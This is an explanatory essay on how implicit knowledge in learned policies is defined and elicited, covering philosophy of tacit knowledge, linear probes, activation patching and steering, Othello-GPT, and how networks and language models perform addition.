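# Implicit knowledge in learned policies and how to elicit it from AI systems

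## What does it mean for a learned policy to know something it does not state?

Implicit knowledge in an AI system is information or skill that shapes what the system does but that the system never states. For example, a chess network takes in a position, encoded as a grid of numbers showing where each piece stands, and returns a score for every legal move. The top score may go to a quiet rook move that a strong player would need several minutes to justify. The network cannot justify the move, because it outputs only scores, and none of them stands for "the back rank is weak". Yet something about the back rank presumably affected the scores. Elicitation refers to procedures that turn such implicit knowledge into a form that people can read, test or learn.

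The chess network is an example of a policy: a function that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A robot's policy maps camera images to motor commands. A language model fits the definition too, since it maps the text so far to the next word or piece of a word. In current systems the function is usually a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes a new list

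h = f(Wx + b),

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is some simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h is the layer's activation. It belongs to one input only, and the next layer takes it as its own starting point. The weights, by contrast, stay the same from one input to the next.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. A program measures how far the network's output is from a target (such as the move a strong player chose, or the word that came next) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of rounds, the network plays well. Nobody has written a rule about back ranks, and the finished weights don't contain a sentence about them.

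### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers debated such cases in people long before neural networks existed. The usual vocabulary comes from Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). Ryle held that knowing how to do something, such as swim, does not reduce to knowing that something is true, such as that Turin is in Italy. He gave the example of a clever player and a stupid one, and argued that telling the stupid player any set of truths would not make him clever.

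A regress argument lay behind the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs it as follows. Suppose that doing anything skilfully requires first considering some truth about how to do it. Considering a truth is itself something one does, so it too requires know-how, and therefore the consideration of a further truth. This would go on without end, and nobody could ever get as far as moving a piece.

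The common reply is that knowledge of a truth can guide an action without being consulted first, so the regress never starts. A driver who knows that the light is red brakes without contemplating that proposition. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, went on to claim that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, a position known as intellectualism. In their definition, quoted in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, a woman named Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way w such that she knows that w is a way for her to ride one, and she entertains this truth "under a practical mode of presentation".

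Someone who watches a swimmer and hears from the instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too" learns a truth about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. The practical mode is supposed to be what this person lacks. Critics call the notion obscure, or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* adds that one can still ask whether a person entertains the truth under the *correct* mode, which restarts the regress. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea less mysterious by comparing practical representations to computer programs, which break a task into steps that the system can already execute. A network's weights arguably do that too, but the comparison doesn't help us determine which truths about chess, if any, a given set of weights represents.

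This dispute matters for elicitation. If Ryle was right, a complete list of the truths behind a policy's play could still fail to capture its skill. The intellectualists hold that there is a truth to find, but even if they are right, reading it may not be enough to play by it. Ryle also remarked that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", and the slow adjustment of weights in training looks much more like inculcating than imparting.

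Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, held that "we know much more than we can tell", as Delaney (1998) puts it in *Knowledge, tacit*. For example, most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi's claim does not settle the argument between Ryle and his critics, since an intellectualist can grant that Hannah cannot put into words the truth she knows about how to stay upright.

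### One cause for everything a rule covers

None of this explains how an outsider could establish that a system is guided by a particular rule it never states. W. V. Quine raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many different sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, and if she states none of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides her.

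The philosopher Martin Davies argued in 1990 that whether a system has tacit knowledge depends on how it works inside, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his account to language models. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is weaker than explicit knowledge, as in the hand-built system Cyc, where a program looks up stored statements, but stronger than mere conformity to a rule. An image classifier that separates cats from dogs conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog", but it may conform just as well to a rule about slitted and round pupils. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils could show which rule better describes its behavior, but not what causes that behavior.

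On Davies's account, a system tacitly knows a rule only if it contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all the input-output pairs the rule covers. Davies calls this causal systematicity, and he adds two supporting conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, and inputs that are alike in meaning must share some property that routes them all to the common mechanism. He calls this property syntactic structure.

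Budding illustrates the idea with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". For a concrete version, suppose there are six differently worded prompts, three about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Brandenburg Gate. Network A has two internal units. Unit e is 1 for any Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 otherwise, and unit g does the same for the Brandenburg Gate. The score for "Paris" is e and the score for "Berlin" is g. Network B has six units, each of which is 1 for exactly one prompt. The three units for Eiffel Tower prompts feed "Paris" and the other three feed "Berlin". Both networks complete all six sentences correctly, so nobody could tell them apart from these answers.

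If we disconnect unit e in Network A from "Paris" and connect it to "Berlin", all three Eiffel Tower answers change at once. Rewiring one unit in Network B the same way changes only one answer. In Network A, a single state produces every answer covered by the rule "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", whereas Network B has memorised a list of answers. This also answers Quine, because two systems with the same behaviour can respond differently to an intervention, and the difference shows which rule has a cause of its own.

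Davies did not think real networks would pass this test. In the toy case, unit e switches on for every Eiffel Tower prompt because the example stipulates it. A network with distributed representation has no such unit, because each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Since the coffee inputs have no property common to them all, nothing ensures that they go through one mechanism, which Davies requires for tacit knowledge. A drawback of this verdict is that it puts a network that handles new wordings well in the same class as Network B, which cannot handle any.

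Budding replies by relaxing the condition. Language models begin by turning each word into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that words of similar meaning get similar lists. She proposes that similar embeddings can play the role that Davies gave to an identical shared property. This is plausible, but similarity makes common processing likely without guaranteeing it, and Budding grants that it is hard to confirm directly. Her case therefore rests on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They located layers in the middle of a language model where a pattern for a subject ("Eiffel Tower") seemed to call up a pattern for its properties. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the Eiffel Tower called up Rome. The edited model behaved roughly like Network A, giving the new answer even for paraphrases that the edit had not targeted, while mostly keeping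 its answers about unrelated subjects.

This holds only roughly, since some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases and some spilled into unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits at other places in the network succeeded about as well, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored at the edited location. The common cause may be spread over several layers. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and the model she discusses, GPT-J, was an early one. The result also depends on how broad a rule is tested. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* that knowledge in a model's weights can be directional: a model may recall the second part of a fact from the first but not the first from the second. Such a model could have a common cause for every paraphrase in one direction but none for the fact as a whole.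 In real networks, tacit knowledge in Davies's sense therefore seems to be a matter of degree and to depend on the range of cases checked.

Philosophers also dispute whether such a structure counts as knowledge, since a speaker can follow a rule of syntax without having the concepts needed to state it. Budding leaves that question open and keeps the term because it helps explain behaviour.

### Decodable, used, reportable

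Writers use the word "implicit" for different things. Gao and colleagues call knowledge implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or activations. Drayson, in *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, uses the word for knowledge that its possessor cannot articulate. Suppose a language model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. Its knowledge is implicit by Gao and colleagues' definition, since it sits in the weights, where nobody can read it. The same knowledge is explicit by Drayson's test of articulation, at least if one sets aside her further requirement that the knower be conscious of it. Davies uses a third test, which concerns causes.

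It is better to ask separately whether an observer can decode a piece of information from the network's activations, whether the network uses it to produce its output, and whether the system can report it. Researchers usually decode information with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. To test whether the network uses the information, they have to change something inside the network, for instance by patching in activations from another input.

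Information can be decodable from a network without affecting its output. Suppose we add to Network A a unit q that has the value 1 whenever the prompt begins with "To see", and that has no connection to either answer. Anyone who reads q can tell with perfect accuracy how the prompt began, but changing q never changes the network's answer. Trained networks can also contain unused information, and good performance does not reveal which information a network uses. Budding recounts the case of an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because the horse pictures in its data carried a watermark. The horse's shape was visible in every picture, and traces of it may well have survived in the activations, but the label depended on the watermark.

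A policy can also use information that it cannot report. The chess network is the extreme case, since it has no words at all, but a policy that produces language can have the same limitation. Suppose a small language model is trained only on children's stories. It writes "the dogs run" and "the dog runs", so the number of the noun must affect its choice of verb form. But it would not give a useful answer if asked for the rule of agreement, because none of the stories mentioned one. Many fluent speakers also cannot state most of the grammar rules they follow.

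Conversely, a system may be able to report a rule without using it. Ryle, adapting a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's, described a student who understands the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher supplies the missing rule, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts the rule and can repeat it, but still does not draw the conclusion. Ryle concluded that people show they know a rule by acting in accordance with it, which is different from being able to cite it.

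A system may report a fact, or it may make the stronger claim that this fact produced its answer. Suppose Networks A and B each get the same speech module, trained on guidebooks, and are asked why they completed a sentence with "Paris". Both might reply that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark in Paris. That is true, but as an account of the computation it fits only Network A, where one state stands for the tower. Network B matched a single sentence against a list. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts a craftsman who knows that she cannot explain her skill with a language model that produces explanations whether or not they track its processing. The contrast is a little generous to people, who can also be wrong about their own reasons, but it is right that a model's fluent explanation is no evidence of how the explanation was produced. To learn which of the two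 networks had given a correct account, one would have to examine their internals.

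## How can one tell what information a network holds and uses?

Networks A and B were easy to tell apart because we decided what each unit stood for. A layer in a real network may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody has labelled them. The simplest way to find out whether they carry some piece of information is to try to predict it from them with a probe. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since a probe takes a reading without changing how the network runs.

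Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. We run the model on a few thousand sentences, save one layer's activation at each subject noun, and label it "singular" or "plural". We then train a classifier, called a probe, on most of these labelled activations while keeping the model's own weights frozen. Finally, we measure how often the probe labels the remaining activations correctly. These should come from nouns that weren't in the probe's training data, or it could succeed by memorising which nouns are plural.

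Alain and Bengio's probe computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the activation, W is a table with one row of weights per label, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels this reduces to

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results.

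For example, suppose a layer has two numbers. Two sentences with singular subjects give the activations (0.2, 1.0) and (0.4, 0.1), and two with plural subjects give (1.6, 0.9) and (1.8, 0.2). Only the first number separates the groups, so training might arrive at w = (4, 0) and b = −4. A new sentence with activation (1.5, 0.7) then scores 4 × 1.5 − 4 = 2, which makes the probability of "plural" 0.88. An activation of (0.5, 0.6) scores −2, for a probability of 0.12. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, and moving an activation in that direction makes it more "plural".

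A linear probe uses a simple classifier because it is meant to measure whether information has reached a form that a simple later step could use. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, so if we only wanted to know whether the information was present, we could look at the input. Alain and Bengio illustrate this difference with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only in the photograph. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

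### What a high score can hide

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task, in which each word of the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it everywhere, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No grammar helps with this. A probe has to memorise which word goes with which tag. They then defined

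selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes would have seemed equally informative on the real task alone. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

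Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer. This points to a weakness in their method, since activations that make words easy to identify also help with the control task, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting the language model, had this problem. It scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper had suggested otherwise.

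A control also guards against only the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would rescue the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing scores 0.5. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

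Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it ends up. Imagine sending the labels one at a time to somebody who already has the activations. Before each label, both sides use a probe trained on the labels sent so far to predict the next one. The total cost in bits, in the form that *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) gives for this "online" coding, is

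−Σ log₂ p(correct label t | activation t, probe trained on the labels before t).

Suppose there are 1,000 singular and plural labels. One probe guesses the first 50, which takes 1 bit each, then gives the right label a probability of 0.99, which takes 0.0145 bits each, for a total of about 64 bits. Another probe needs 600 examples to become equally confident, so its total is about 606 bits. Both finish with the same accuracy, but the slower one had a much weaker pattern to learn from. Voita and Titov report that this total, called the description length, is also more stable than accuracy.

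Another check is to run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Alain and Bengio did this with images of handwritten digits and found that the untrained layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random mixtures of the input are often useful features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that probes succeed more easily on random networks as the networks get larger. In its simulation, two hidden factors determined the input, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network of about 100 units.

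They suggest predicting in reverse as well, from the factors to the activations. This works only if the factors account for most of the variation in the layer. In networks of 1,024 units, the factors explained about 20% of the variance when the weights were random and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights, while the ordinary probe did about equally well on both. Pretrained vision models scored between the two. The reverse test is very demanding for a language model, because any one property is likely to account for a small part of a layer that carries thousands, so a low score wouldn't tell us much.

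Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks instead how far a simple summary of the input would already have got. He calls this score the floor, and the best score that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The informative quantity is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg re-examined well-known claims that language models represent geography, truth, their users' demographics and the state of a game board. Some claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text, but for others the text accounted for most of the score.

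Low scores are also hard to interpret. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a negative result is weak evidence of absence because it shows only that a property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear probes in several languages.

These checks all test what the activations contain, not whether the network uses it. Unit q in the toy network registered whether a prompt began with "To see", and it would pass every check even though it fed into nothing.

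### Changing activations to see what the network uses

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information by copying an activation from one run into another. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use pairs of prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet" and "The key near the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and "is". We run the plural prompt and save one layer's activation at "keys". Then we run the singular prompt, replace the same layer's activation at "key" with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If "are" now scores higher than "is", something in the saved activation affects the choice of verb. This is presumably number, since the prompts differ only in number. If the plural prompt had instead begun with "The dogs", the swap would also have changed which noun was represented, making the effect harder to attribute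 to number.

To locate the information more precisely, researchers patch only part of the activation. Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap so that the network gives the expected answer. A network may use the information even if a patch has no effect, because another layer or word may carry a second copy, or later layers may compensate for the change.

A successful patch can also mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, which can switch on parts of the network that are otherwise inactive. They built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Each activation vector has four numbers, and one later unit fires only if the first two add up to more than the last two. The natural activations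 are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B, and none of them makes the unit fire.

A common edit is to add the difference between the averages of the two classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class-B activation. This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two numbers now add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the silent unit fires, and the network answers "A". For this input, the answer comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in how the network normally works, so the edit doesn't confirm that the network tells A from B along this direction, although it seems to. Some departures from natural activations are harmless because later layers ignore them, but the output alone doesn't show whether a given departure is harmless.

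Liu and Chen tested how serious this is by planting such silent pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. Distrusting edits that end up far from natural activations failed as a safeguard. On prompts that call for "he" or "she", two standard distance measures detected the misleading successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Restricting later units to the range they show in normal runs worked much better (0.82 to 1.00) if the planted pathway pushed single units out of range, but it was unreliable if only the combination of values was unusual.

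Methods that search for an effective edit were the most vulnerable. In models with planted pathways that pushed single units out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task came mostly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. Liu and Chen did find possible cases in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the verb-agreement successes of a deliberately restricted search depended on such activity. The problem therefore seems rare for ordinary patches, but it is worth checking for whenever somebody has optimised the edit. The check can still miss odd combinations of normal values.

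Erasure tests whether the network still works without the information. In the two-number example, we can subtract from each activation its component along w, which sets the first number to 0, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. In a real layer, other directions often carry the same property, so one trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a linear probe does no better than guessing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how this affected its predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task, which is a strong reason not to treat probe accuracy as a measure of use.

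Erasing too much will exaggerate a property's importance, because the removed directions may also carry information about other properties that tend to occur with it. A fair comparison erases the same number of random directions. Erasure may also understate the property's importance if nonlinear traces survive, because the network may still be using them. Finally, erasure may produce activations unlike those from real sentences. In the example, no sentence gives a first number of 0. Setting it to the average, 1.0, would not help, since the singular sentences lie near 0.3 and the plural ones near 1.7.

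Steering pushes the activation along a direction instead of removing it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) writes the step as

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and α sets the strength of the push. With α = 1.2, the singular activation (0.4, 0.1) becomes (1.6, 0.1), which looks like a normal plural. With α = 10 it becomes (10.4, 0.1), which looks like nothing the network has processed before. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply the value of a feature by up to 15. Steering shows that a direction can control the output, which is weaker than showing that the network normally relies on it.

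### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to combine probes with interventions uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A move can therefore recolour discs placed much earlier. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but one has to replay the game to know the colours.

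In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on only such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. It never received a board, the rules, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4. After the model had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, and the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

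They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7% on the trained network's seventh layer, but its error stayed above 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

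For the causal test, they picked one disc in a position, for instance a white disc on E6, and edited the activations until the probe classified it as black. They used the same kind of small steps that training uses, but adjusted the activation and kept the weights fixed:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where L is the gap between the probe's reading of the activation x and the desired board. An edit in a single layer would have been too weak, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. They therefore repeated it in every layer from the fourth on. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted wrong inclusions and omissions.

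The edit reduced the network's average number of errors, measured against the new list of legal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. It is hard to explain this second result by memorised sequences, since no legal sequence leads to such a board.

A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

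The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only form weighted sums. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t gives the sign of their product. A hidden layer can compute it, so the nonlinear probe of 2022 had probably done part of the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang had warned about this, though in this case the underlying claim survived. We can also put the two linear scores on Garg's scale. The floor is 61.8%, which Nanda and colleagues report as the accuracy of always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game. It is the same for both sets of labels, because at any given move each colour belongs to one player. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. On this scale,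 the probe for black and white covers about 35% of the range and the probe for "mine" and "yours" about 99%.

The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction once to the activation in each layer, rather than making repeated small steps, and the errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to delete a disc reduced them to 0.02.

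They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct list of moves often appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the network works out the board and then derives the moves from it. They suggest that late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal, the network can use simpler cues. But the same edits worked in endgames too, with 0.112 errors on average. The board representation therefore has an influence in endgames, but probably not all of the computation depends on it.

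Later work has extended the result and clarified its limits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that the models learned similar board features. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in models trained on several versions of the rules at once. A probe trained on one version could steer the model's play in another almost as well as that version's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the probe found the exact direction the network uses, since a range of overlapping directions would have worked.

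Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for representations of the rules as well as the board in Othello-GPT. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves, and could distinguish moves onto an occupied square from moves that enclose nothing or would be legal only for the opponent. They have not yet tested whether pushing activations along the probe directions would make the network break the corresponding rule, so for now the results show only that this information can be decoded. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% near the end of the game. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate reported in 2022, which counted only the network's top choice.

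Much also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games by human experts, and the best nonlinear probe still got more than 90% of squares right. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues found, as Cao and colleagues recount, that this version does not treat the same board as the same state. It may predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the identical position. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it goes on to produce invalid.

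## How can a network carry a skill without a description of it?

A mechanical clock adds hours without containing a rule for doing so. If it shows 7 and we turn the hour hand forward by 8 hours, it shows 3, because the hand moves in a circle and returns to its starting point every 12 hours. A computer program for the same sum might contain the line "add the numbers, and subtract 12 if the total is 12 or more", which the processor reads and carries out. The clock has no such line and no part that could read one.

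A network's weights are more like a clock's gears than a line of code. We can describe their effect with a rule, but nothing in the network looks the rule up before acting, so Ryle's regress doesn't arise. One small network turned out to work almost literally like a clock.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 whenever it reaches 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right too. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it did the addition.

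The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus, and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and adds two angles using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

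It then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

With k = 1, this reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b, plus or minus a multiple of p. The last step is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate c and can be stored in the weights.

For 7 + 8 modulo 12 with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5, and 8 becomes 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3. The candidate c = 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. This calculation doesn't involve comparing the total with 12 or subtracting 12 from it.

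The lead over 2 and 4 is small. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the network widens it by doing the same addition on several circles with different frequencies. In our example, a second circle with k = 5 gives 2 and 4 a score of −0.87, which cancels their scores on the first. The total for 3 is now 2, and the next highest totals, for 1 and 5, are only 1. The network trained on 113 numbers used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

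The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Of the 512 units in the network's hidden layer, 433 each closely followed sines and cosines of a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error. Removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%, so the parts the account leaves out were making the network slightly worse. In Davies's terms, this is a clear case of Network A, because a handful of states cause all 12,769 answers.

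The network started out more like Network B. It first memorised its training pairs and failed on most others, until its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. But when Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network, keeping only the five frequencies in their output, the error began to fall well before the jump. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, the circular method was forming in the weights while the network's performance on new pairs hardly changed. The improvement appeared only as training removed the memorised answers. So for thousands of passes, the network contained much of a general skill that a behavioural test would have missed.

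Other networks learn the same sums differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. It's also easy to miss a simple mechanism by describing it in the wrong terms, as happened with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the exponent that turns a fixed base into that number. Modulo 7 and with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. The network can therefore multiply by adding the exponents, 2 + 4, on a circle.

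### How language models add

A network trained only on modular addition can use all its weights for one neat method. Language models learn arithmetic from text along with everything else, and two groups that examined some of the same models reached seemingly opposed conclusions.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to study how four models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. They found that a few attention heads, which move information between words, copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, where later layers work out the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to compute it. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons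 to such patterns and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics".

Such crude rules can still produce an exact answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 165, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three points.

To check that the neurons matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

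Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined Llama3.1-8B and two of the four models from the earlier study, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the activation for a number *a* below 100 largely follows nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The pair with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the pair with T = 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. They call the shape a helix because the activation circles as *a* increases.

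Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this helix by patching in a reconstruction built from these nine quantities instead of the full activation. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 3.09 for a reconstruction from powers of a. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They conclude that the models add by rotation, much as the small network does, but they could not find the step where a model multiplies the cosines and sines. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

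The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for results ending in 8 is responding to one position on the T = 10 circle. To do so, it needs information about the last digits of both numbers. The helix account explains, at least in outline, where that information comes from, which the bag of heuristics leaves unexplained.

To decide between them, one could test whether every answer depends on a common state that represents the sum. We could move the helix for a + b one step forward, turning each circle by the matching amount, for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. If every answer goes up by one, the helix is their common cause. If only some do, depending on which neurons match the problem, then the separate heuristics contribute much of the computation. The existing patching experiments come close to this test, but their results are averages over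 100 pairs of prompts, which could hide differences between sums.

Later work gives some support to a common cause. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months with the same addition mechanism. Asked for the month six months after August, it would first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to the circles involved. We wouldn't expect the topics to share these neurons if the model had a separate bag of rules for each one. The result covers only addition in one model, though. The 2024 and 2025 studies also used only numbers that a model reads as a single unit. A model that reads 226 as three digits has to combine them, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence that some models have attention heads for passing on carries.

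The models probably form a shared representation of the sum, which many partly redundant neurons then read. How they form it is still unclear, and asking them doesn't help, since Claude, for example, describes the carrying method taught in school.

### Carrying a task as one direction

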